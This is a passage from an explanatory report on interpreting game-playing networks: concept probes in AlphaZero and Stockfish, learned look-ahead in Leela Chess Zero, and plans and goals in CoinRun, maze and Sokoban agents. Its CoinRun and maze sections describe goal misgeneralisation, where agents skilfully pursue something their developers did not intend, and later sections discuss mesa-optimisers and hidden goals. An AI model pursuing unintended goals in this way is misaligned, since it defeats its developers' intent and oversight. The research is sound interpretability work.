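Pálsson and Björnsson then examined positions where the formula and the network gave a clear advantage to opposite sides. The formula often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, and the network was more realistic. They conclude that the network has some better way of assessing king safety than the handwritten term. They base this on inspecting examples and did not locate the better method inside the network. Their finding does show that a poor probe result is ambiguous, because the human definition of the concept may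 be at fault.

They also found that the network's score reflected forks, promotions and mating attacks that the old version could detect only by searching. McGrath and colleagues had linked AlphaZero's look-ahead partly to its training in predicting moves. Stockfish's network has no policy head, so learning to predict moves can't be necessary for look-ahead. The way the Stockfish team trained the first such network suggests a simpler explanation. If a network learns from scores that already include some search, it does better by recognising what a search would find.

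### Concepts that people lack

A probe can only find concepts that researchers have chosen to test for. McGrath and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels and breaks the activations of each layer into 36 recurring patterns. One pattern in an early layer corresponded to the number of the opponent's pieces that could move to each square. Most of the patterns in later layers remained unexplained.

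Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found something similar in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed four of its 18 layers for six strategic ideas, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). In the early layers, probes distinguished positions with a concept from those without it with up to about 85 percent accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy had fallen to between 50 and 65 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

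Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as increasingly "alien". That may be right, but there are more ordinary explanations. The network is built to score moves, and once it has used the fact that a knight stands on a good square, it may not keep that information in an easily readable form. The earliest layer they probed was the second, so some of the high early accuracy may reflect how visible these ideas are on the board.

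They also tested the probes on 240 positions they collected from Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. Strong players labelled the positions. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these, and the best method's score for knight outposts fell from 84 to 72 percent. Lomasov and colleagues put the general drop at 10 to 20 percent, although their detailed results show drops of about 1 to 12 percentage points. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, which is consistent with its much weaker play at Chess960. But the probes were also trained on ordinary chess, and may themselves rely on patterns that are common only there. Probes trained only on Chess960 also did poorly, but they had very few positions to learn from.

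Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the unfamiliar material directly. They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, in the hope of catching ideas that it had learned late. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it had rejected. They then looked for a direction v, with few non-zero weights, such that

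v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ stands for the activations along the chosen line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. If the weighted sum runs 2, 3, 5 along the chosen line and 2, 1, 1 along the other, v might track something AlphaZero was trying to increase. They reversed the inequality to look for things it was avoiding.

This produces many directions, most of them useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues therefore tried to teach each candidate concept to an earlier copy of AlphaZero, which at first agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained on these positions improved much more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

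Next they checked whether each concept was easier to reconstruct from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original ones. This filter is only a rough guide to novelty, because grandmasters know things that do not show up in a sample of their games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these concepts. They attempted one set without help, studied AlphaZero's solutions to it, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

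| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and did worse on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moves a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then brings it back to the grandmaster's square. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so White stands better after a sacrifice that would otherwise lose.

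Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, which seems fair for four people and about a hundred answers. They acknowledge that the training may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to settle this. The experiment with student networks included that comparison, so it gives stronger evidence that the directions capture something specific.

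Together with Lomasov and colleagues' results, this suggests that human concepts may be the least useful guide in the last layers of a strong network, just before it outputs a move. Schut and colleagues concentrated on AlphaZero's final layers. At layer 19, activations from its own games varied along 8,269 independent directions, against 7,857 for human games, although the raw boards from the two sets were almost equally varied. A low probe score there does not, on its own, show whether the network has discarded the human concept, stored it differently or replaced it with a better one.

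Searching without labels avoids that problem, but researchers then need another way to tell real concepts from noise. In chess, they can use AlphaZero's moves as an answer key because those moves are reliably stronger than a grandmaster's. Systems in fields without an answer key would be much harder to study this way. Even in chess, Schut and colleagues could describe the surviving concepts only roughly. The grandmasters learned to find more of AlphaZero's moves, but that would not necessarily help them notice when one of its ideas was wrong.

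## Intervening in a chess network to test for look-ahead

Researchers have used probes and a series of interventions on Leela Chess Zero's network to test whether it chooses a move by looking at later ones.

For these experiments, the researchers switched off Leela's search and took the policy head's top-ranked move, so each move comes from a single pass through the network's 15 layers. A bot playing this way has still reached a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, below the best humans but far above most amateurs. Handwritten engines play that well only by examining future positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether Leela's network does something similar internally or just recognises patterns in the current position.

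Leela is a transformer that processes the 64 squares of the board the way a language model processes words. Each square has its own residual stream of 768 numbers, and attention heads carry information between squares. The policy head scores a move using only the final numbers at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

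In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, where Black has to capture it with a pawn. White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, the activations at h4 should matter while it is still choosing the knight move.

### Activation patching

Activation patching requires a second board, nearly identical to the puzzle, on which the knight move no longer works. The researcher runs this altered board through the network and saves the activations, then runs the original puzzle but replaces the activations at one square in one layer with the saved ones. The remaining layers run as usual. If the knight move becomes much less likely, the original activations there held information the network needed. If nothing changes, they may have held nothing relevant, or the network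 may have had the same information elsewhere.

Jenner and colleagues measured the change in the log odds of the correct move,

ln( p / (1 − p) )

where p is the move's probability. Suppose p is 50 percent. The odds are then 1 and the log odds are 0. If patching lowers the log odds by 1.88, the new odds are e^(−1.88), or about 0.153, and the new probability is 0.153/1.153, or about 13 percent. The same reduction would take a move from 90 percent to 58 percent.

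If the altered board is very different from the puzzle, most squares have different activations, and patching almost anywhere will change the move. If the difference is obvious, such as an extra enemy pawn attacking the knight's new square, a network with no look-ahead would react to it too. Jenner and colleagues used a much weaker chess network to find subtler changes. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept the boards that cut Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10 percent but hardly changed the weak network's probability for it. From these they picked the board that changed the weak network's probabilities across all moves the least.

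They also used the weak network to choose the puzzles. They started with 900,000 from Lichess and threw out any in which the weak network gave one of the solver's moves a probability above 10 percent, or Leela gave one a probability below 50 percent. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, since otherwise there would be no single third move to look for. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

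In the early layers, patching had the largest effect on the square where the two boards differed, as expected, since the rest of the input was identical. In the last layers, it had the largest effect on the first move's landing square, which the policy head reads. In between, the third move's landing square stood out. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle, which averaged only 0.55, enough to take a move from 50 percent to about 37 percent. The comparison is demanding because it sets one square against whichever of the 61 others had the largest effect in each puzzle.

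In puzzles where the opponent's reply was on a different square, that square had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter.

### Cutting a single connection

Information on h4 can only affect a knight move to g6 if some part of the network carries it there. To find that part, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the network's 360 attention heads in turn. Patching L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

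For every pair of squares, a head computes a number that sets how much information moves from one square to the other, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries per head. In about 30 percent of the puzzles, the largest entry in L12H12 was the one that moves information from the third move's landing square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). To test whether the network depended on this connection, the researchers used ablation, which removes a part instead of replacing its activations. They set only that entry to zero.

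In more than 10 percent of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower its probability from 50 percent to 18 percent. Zeroing the other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. Removing a single entry can change the move, which is remarkable because the network has about 1.5 million such entries.

Other heads appear to help work out what a future move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads whose entries follow the knight's moves, 27 that follow the bishop's and 29 that follow the rook's. In the example, a rook head could carry information about what a rook on h4 would attack. To test this, they zeroed the entries leading out of the third move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that would move there. They spared the link to the square the piece would come from, so that the network could still represent the move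 but not its consequences. They used only puzzles with more than three moves, and in 60 percent of these the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Zeroing the same entries in the heads for other pieces, or the entries leading out of a random square, had little effect.

They also trained a probe that compared the activations of pairs of squares, much as an attention head does. After layer 12, it predicted the third move with 92 percent accuracy, while the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network was only 15 percent accurate.

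Nobody has yet used this probe to redirect the network. In *38.3*, an episode of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2024), Jenner said that removing the probe's direction from the activations often damaged Leela's play, but so did random changes. It would be more convincing if writing a different third move into the activations made Leela switch to the first move that prepares for it. The interventions on squares and heads are therefore much better evidence that Leela uses future moves than the probe is, even though the probe's 92 percent accuracy is easier to understand.

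### Look-ahead or pattern recognition

These results come from 2.5 percent of a collection that was itself limited to tactical puzzles. In a post with the same title as the paper, Jenner says that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in ordinary ones. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83 percent of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, compared with 47 percent of the original collection. The effects were generally weaker in the remaining puzzles, where the special entry in L12H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 entries combined. Jenner told Filan that some puzzles showed no effect at all, even after the filtering.

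A reader of the post raised a more basic objection. The network might have learned that a knight move to g6 tends to work when the king is in the corner, a rook can reach the h-file and nothing guards h4. Checking for this pattern requires information about h4, so disrupting that information would make the knight move less likely even if the network never represented the position after the capture. The reader considers real look-ahead to be a general procedure that can find a checkmate unlike any in training.

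Jenner replied that there is no sharp line between a pattern and an algorithm. A network could learn the pattern for one set of squares or, more generally, for any edge of the board, any rook checkmate, or any trapped piece. At some point it becomes reasonable to call what it has learned an algorithm. Jenner guesses that Leela is somewhere in the middle.

The objection seems right about the patching results, which a sufficiently elaborate pattern could produce, but it is less persuasive about the attention heads. L12H12 makes the same kind of connection for different pieces on different squares, and there is no obvious reason to expect this if Leela had memorised each pattern separately. In this report, look-ahead means using representations of future moves to choose the present one, and the evidence that Leela does this in these puzzles is fairly good. It does not show that Leela could calculate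 an unfamiliar kind of combination.

The experiments also follow only one line of play, so they do not show that the network searches by comparing several. Jenner came closer to testing this in a few puzzles with two ways to start a checkmate. Disrupting one left the value head's estimate high, while disrupting both made it fall. This would be expected if the network took the better of two options, but the team never tested it systematically.

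Jenner describes the work as "only mildly useful for AI safety", partly because it did not reveal a goal. If Leela were pursuing something that only tends to accompany winning, Jenner writes, these results would probably not have exposed it. Chess also makes the work unusually easy, because the researchers knew the rules and used stronger engines to identify which future move to look for. With an AI system acting in the real world, they might not know the true reason for even one action.

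One reader was more hopeful, arguing that if researchers could read the future actions that explain a system's current one, they could spot a dangerous plan without finding the goal behind it. Jenner accepted that an explicit goal might matter less than the post had implied.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, again counting both players' turns, so the seventh is the solver's fourth move. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves. For the seventh, accuracy was low but still better than on an untrained network, so the seventh move is probably close to the limit of how far ahead Leela represents.

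Patching the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect when the opponent's fourth move captured on the square where the solver's third had just landed, but almost none when the fourth move landed on the square the solver would use next. The same pattern held for the third move, and the head L12H12 showed it at different points in the line. This suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at several distances instead of learning a separate one for each. Another head, L12H17, seemed to matter more in lines that didn't end in checkmate.

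Cruz also studied alternative lines of play, using 609 puzzles in which Leela gave roughly equal probability to two good first moves, one beginning line A and the other line B. Patching the landing square of B's *third* move often made Leela more likely to play A's *first* move, and vice versa. So the network represents something about how both lines continue, and each continuation affects its choice of first move.

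Following two lines is closer to search than following one, but the network may not have a separate step that compares them. The policy head's probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so anything that weakens B automatically strengthens A. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Reading a move from every layer

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, because in those they knew which continuation to look for. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) looked at puzzles that Leela gets wrong.

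Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens (a logit is a raw score before the network turns it into a probability). This method takes the residual stream partway through the network, skips the remaining layers and feeds it straight to the policy head. The output shows which move the network would play if it stopped there. Each layer in Leela also rescales the residual stream, so they kept the later rescaling steps and zeroed everything else that the later layers would have added.

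The moves read out this way could have been meaningless, because the policy head never receives intermediate activations in normal use. To check, Sandmann and colleagues had the layers play against one another. Ratings rose from 351 for the input alone to about 1,000 after six layers, 1,670 after the second-last layer and 2,268 for the full network. Early layers tended to favour simple captures, and some later ones favoured checks.

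They also found many "forgotten puzzles", in which the correct move was the favourite at some middle layer but not in the final output. In one, the second-to-last layer gives the correct move, a queen sacrifice, a 57 percent probability and a quiet pawn move 9 percent. In the final output, each has about 36 percent, with the pawn move very slightly ahead.

They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles using filters close to those of Jenner and colleagues. To select positions whose solution Leela could follow, they kept only puzzles where it gave high probability to the solver's later moves once the first had been played for it. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87 percent of the puzzles, and Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68 percent. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those are checkmates in two, where very little look-ahead should be enough.

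Failed look-ahead does not seem to be the explanation, because Sandmann and colleagues found much the same results when they repeated the earlier experiments on these positions. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect. In 62 percent of cases, zeroing the single entry in L12H12 had a larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles.

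Even when the look-ahead mechanism is working, the correct move may appear in the middle layers by luck, since there are 15 readings in which it could turn up. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether look-ahead produced the move, using 2,068 puzzles in which patching had found look-ahead and the correct move was still the favourite at the second-to-last layer. When they cut the L12H12 entry, the correct move lost first place in 30 percent of the puzzles, compared with 10 percent when they cut all the other entries in that head. Cutting a similar entry in a second head as well raised the figure to 44 percent. These are minimum figures, because information can travel by other routes, but they directly support the claim that look-ahead found the solution for only a substantial minority of these puzzles.

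### Steering against safe play

The network usually drops the correct move very late. In 63 percent of the forgotten puzzles, that move still ranks first after the last layer's attention heads have acted, so the neurons in that layer must displace it. Because the replacement is so often a quiet move, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play.

They measured this preference with four terms from Stockfish's old handwritten formula: the safety of each side's king and the threats each side is making. For each layer they calculated

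preference = sum over legal moves of (probability of the move × change in the term)

Suppose a sacrifice lowers the safety of the player's own king by 0.4 and a quiet move raises it by 0.1. A layer that gives the sacrifice 70 percent and the quiet move 30 percent has a preference of −0.28 + 0.03 = −0.25. A layer that gives the sacrifice 20 percent and the quiet move 80 percent has a preference of −0.08 + 0.08 = 0. Across 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games, the preference for safer play rose steadily through the late layers.

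A trend across layers is only a correlation, so the next step was steering. Sandmann and colleagues calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase one of these preferences in the final output. They then changed the activations at every square to

h′ = h + α·s·v

where h is the original list of activations, v is the direction (scaled to length 1), s is the average length of the lists in that layer, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes against the preference.

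The best setting, at the second-to-last layer with α = −0.5, made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues chose it using a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where the modified network solved 519 that the original Leela had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved. On forgotten puzzles outside that set, it recovered 71.7 percent, far more than random directions did.

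That figure needs careful interpretation, because the solutions to 98 percent of the forgotten puzzles begin with an aggressive move (a capture, a check or a sacrifice), so almost any push towards such moves should help. Steering also solved 34 percent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, which had no forgotten answer to restore. Sandmann and colleagues found that directions more closely tied to aggressive moves did tend to work somewhat better, but three of their four safe-play directions worked better than this tie would predict.

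Steering at a much earlier layer gave more specific evidence. It recovered 240 forgotten puzzles, and about three quarters of the gain in the correct move's log odds came in the final layer, where the network normally drops that move. A preference for safety therefore probably displaces many correct moves, although Sandmann and colleagues do not know how the network implements this preference.

The final layer adds about 600 rating points in ordinary games, so it isn't simply a defect. The policy head is trained to match the results of a search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move an average weight of 93 percent, so the training target didn't favor the cautious moves. They suggest that caution is a good rule in most games and that the network also applies it in rare positions where it is wrong.

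### An evaluation that does not decide the move

Jenner and colleagues report that their look-ahead results also hold for Leela's value head, probably because it shares nearly all of its network with the policy head. On the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0 percent of cases the value head estimated a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela preferred.

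Each of those two estimates requires making a move on the board and running the network again. On the puzzle position itself, the value head gives an average winning chance of only 21.6 percent and rates a draw as more likely than a win. Its average estimate rises to 75.6 percent only after the correct move is made. The two heads therefore do not contradict each other about the same position, and the estimates do not show that Leela identifies the right move but plays another.

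Even so, this result complicates the comparison between digital neuroscience and reading a chess program's score. Shannon's program always plays the move its scores favour, whereas Leela can have an accurate, readable evaluation that doesn't determine its choice. Anyone who predicted Leela's choice between these two moves from its evaluations would be wrong 97 percent of the time, even though the evaluations are right. Sandmann and colleagues selected puzzles that Leela fails, so we can't infer from this how often it happens in ordinary play.

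Switching the search back on restores the evaluation's influence. With a search of eight positions, Leela plays the correct first move in 54 percent of the forgotten puzzles. This rises to 92 percent with 128 positions and 99 percent with 2,048. The network's weights are the same in every case, so a researcher who inspected only the network could not tell which move the complete engine will play.

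## Finding plans and goals in maze and puzzle agents

Leela's network learned to match the results of a search, and some ability to look ahead would help with that. Agents in simple mazes and puzzles have usually learned from reward alone. These agents and their environments are small enough that researchers can look for a goal or a complete plan in the activations, overwrite it and watch where the agent goes.

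### A value estimate traced to coins and hazards

In the video game CoinRun, the agent runs to the right, dodges enemies and buzzsaws, and collects a coin at the end of the level. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied a network with two outputs much like AlphaZero's policy and value heads. Only the coin earns a reward, so the value is roughly the network's estimate of its chance of finishing the level.

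To find out which objects on the screen this estimate came from, they raised the activations in the third of the network's five image-processing layers from zero to their actual levels in ten steps. At each step they measured how much each activation contributed to the estimate. Activations that tended to contribute together matched kinds of object. Coins mostly raised the estimate, while buzzsaws and enemies mostly lowered it.

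This explained some odd estimates. In one frame the value jumped from 95 to 98 percent because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another it fell from 94 to 85 percent because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

Hilton and colleagues then edited the weights to remove the buzzsaw feature. If their account was right, the agent should start hitting buzzsaws but otherwise play as before. As expected, failures due to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent of levels, and other failures did not increase. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, buzzsaws caused it to fail 32 percent of levels, so the network must have other ways of detecting them besides the feature they removed.

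This is quite close to the chess program's printout, but it doesn't show what the agent's goal is. Hilton and colleagues point out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. A network could therefore base its estimate on either.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Moving the coin can show whether an agent is seeking the coin or the end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with an agent trained on a slightly different version of CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often missed it and ran competently to the end of the level.

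They called this goal misgeneralisation: in an unfamiliar situation, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something its developers did not intend. This differs from incompetence, such as falling into the first pit, and from a mistake in the reward, which was for the coin all along. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this agent to explain the problem.

More varied training largely fixes the problem in this game, but developers have to know what to vary. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere in the level.

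Whether an agent has misgeneralised also depends on what its designers intended, as with Hubinger and colleagues' red doors. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a similar case, with a yellow line as the goal. In that study, even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, so researchers have to measure an agent's skill as well as its preference.

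### A maze agent with two aims

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internal workings of one of these agents. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

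Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Predicting that the agent would always go to the cheese would have been right in 71.4 percent of them, and a formula based on three distances was right in 82.4 percent. Cheese that was close in a straight line attracted the agent more, even after allowing for the number of steps needed to reach it. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze affects which one it pursues, although the formula leaves a good deal of the agent's behaviour unexplained.

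The network processes the maze as a stack of grids, called channels, whose activations correspond to places in the maze. About halfway through, it has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 whose activations were high wherever the cheese was. When they replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze with the cheese in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the split changed in 40 percent of cases. When the other maze had its cheese in the same place, the move changed in only 11 percent.

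The researchers could also redirect the agent by hand. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to +5.5 often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, past the real cheese. They scored this by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading straight to the chosen square. If those are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the score is the cube root of 0.243, or about 0.62. In 13 × 13 mazes with no cheese, editing one activation gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. This is only partial control, since an agent that made each move of a ten-move route with probability 0.65 would complete it without a wrong turn about 1 percent of the time. Moving real cheese around worked better, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

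This was a small, incomplete version of Wentworth's proposal to retarget a network's search, but it is debatable whether the edit changed the agent's goal. The channels represent where the cheese is, so writing a new location into them may be more like showing the agent imaginary cheese than changing its goal. Another experiment by Mini and colleagues fits this reading. When they subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese, the agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, and often acted as if it could not see any. Adding the difference had no effect. They also found no channels for the corner goal, though they found a direction that pushed the agent towards the corner. Someone who read only the 11 channels would know where the cheese was but not whether the agent would go there.

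In the AXRP interview, Garriga-Alonso thought it broadly right that trained networks have several competing drives. But he doubted that mazes reveal much about planning, because this agent could do well by heading up and to the right and correcting its mistakes. His team had trained a different network on mazes and found that it used a very simple method, blocking off every dead end until only the route was left. They wanted a task in which a careless move could not be undone.

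### Reading and rewriting a plan in Sokoban

The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck. The standard levels have four boxes and an 8 × 8 playing area. The agent gains 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.1 for every step.

The network uses a design that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019. It has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. It is recurrent, so it carries activations over from one move to the next. Each layer has 32 channels laid out like the board. The network has no built-in simulator for trying out moves, but it solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move.

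Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained two kinds of probe on the network's activations at single squares of the board. One predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Each could also predict that this would never happen. Both did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Adding the neighbouring squares' activations hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the square concerned.

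When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they changed when one turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate as the network kept computing.

They then tried to change the agent's plan, which nobody had managed to do with Leela. They built levels with a short route and a long one. On the short route they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations, and at the start of the long route they added the direction for the required move. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates, with those for directions from untrained probes in brackets.

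| Layer edited | Agent takes the long route | Agent pushes a box along the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| 2 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| 3 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

This is stronger evidence of planning than the patching results in chess, because the researchers chose the new behaviour in advance. But the levels were simple and made for the experiment. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used standard difficult levels and a more precise edit. Edits to box movements worked 49 percent of the time on average. The figure was 82.5 percent in a more generous test, which counted a success if any of the three other directions worked without getting a box stuck. Edits to the agent's own movements rarely worked.

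When researchers stopped editing in a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. So replacing the plan did not replace whatever goal it served.

The same team explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level, although every step loses it points. The network had apparently learned to do this to give itself more time to compute. Its plan tends to be worse than usual when it starts circling and then improves faster than usual. Making the agent wait six steps before moving removed about 75 percent of the early circles. When the researchers trained a version that could stand still for a smaller penalty, it replaced many circling steps with waiting.

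### How the network builds a route

A probe can find a plan without showing where it came from. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the plan's origin from the network's weights. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 carry the plan directly. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high activation on a square means that a box there will go right. Clearing what the 59 channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37. Clearing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the difference is not just due to the number of channels cleared.

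The network starts building a route by detecting boxes and targets and activating the squares next to them. Small grids of weights then copy each activation to the next square in the same direction, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker weights allow turns, so a route tends to go straight until something blocks it. Walls produce negative activations, which travel back along the route and erase it, leaving room for an alternative. When Taufeeque and colleagues made these negative activations positive, they prevented the erasure in 85 percent of cases in the channels for distant moves, but only 49 percent in the channels for imminent moves.

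Sometimes two routes are equally good, such as down then right and right then down. Both are active at first, but channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, and soon only the slightly stronger route remains active. Both routes stayed active when the connections between the two directions were removed.

The account also suggested a way to fix the original network's failure on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15, which happens because its activations fade along long routes. Multiplying the weights that maintain those activations by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 × 25. Four separately trained networks had similar channels and weights, which makes it less likely that the researchers were reading a pattern into one network.

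### Does it have an evaluation or an objective?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to look for a value for each plan and did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. By 2025, they instead argued that the path activations themselves act as a value function. In their account, targets raise these activations, obstacles lower them, and the strongest one determines where a box goes. They present the network as a real example of a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that is itself an optimiser.

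The reward drops by 0.1 points with every step, but these activations do not measure the length of a route. To show this, the researchers wrote two routes into the network's activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. It apparently prefers whichever route connects first, which in normal play is usually the shortest.

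The evidence that this network plans is very good, but "mesa-optimiser" seems too strong a term because Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective. Here the same numbers represent a proposed route and determine its strength, and nobody has found a separate representation of a solved level. The competition between routes resembles the comparison of futures that Garriga-Alonso had hoped to find, but it happens square by square instead of between complete outcomes. The account is also incomplete, since twenty-one channels have no label and the researchers cannot explain what determines when the network switches between boxes.

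### How far this carries to larger models

Researchers could find the plan in Sokoban partly because the network's channels are laid out like the board. Language models have no such layout, and a large one has too many channels to inspect by hand. AI may be able to do some of this work. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and Bush and colleagues' research question, but not their paper or access to the web. The agents recovered an average of 76 percent of the findings. They might have remembered some from training, but other systems using the same models recovered at most 19 percent. The team of agents did best at probing, was weaker on interventions, and missed the finding that the network plans from both ends.

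Another possible approach is to predict an agent's goal from its training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, though these agents are still small.

A language model acting as an agent may represent which move is best, yet often choose another. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied three such models on a 5 × 5 grid where the agent sees only adjacent squares and has to remember the rest. They trained a probe to predict how far each possible move would leave the agent from its destination, given what it had seen so far. In 34 to 58 percent of decisions, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first but the model chose a worse one. In less than 2 percent, the model chose the best move but the probe ranked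 a worse one first. Since the researchers trained the probe on correct distances, some of its accuracy may come from that training rather than from the model. But the probe also did well when a wall forced a detour, where measuring the distance to the destination without accounting for the wall gives the wrong answer.

Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects. Luo and colleagues had more success with directions learned from how activations change when the available actions actually differ in value. In a simulated web shop, using these directions to favour the actions that the probe rated higher raised one model's average score from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1. The largest of the three models has 32 billion weights, about 25,000 times as many as the Sokoban network, but is far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

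## Tracing circuits in language models

Researchers have to decide what counts as a part of a language model before they can trace how one part affects another, because the model has no board-shaped channels to inspect.

### Why single neurons looked unreadable

Early attempts to interpret language models through their neurons, the obvious place to start, went badly. Cammarata recalls two from 2023. In one, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the other, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

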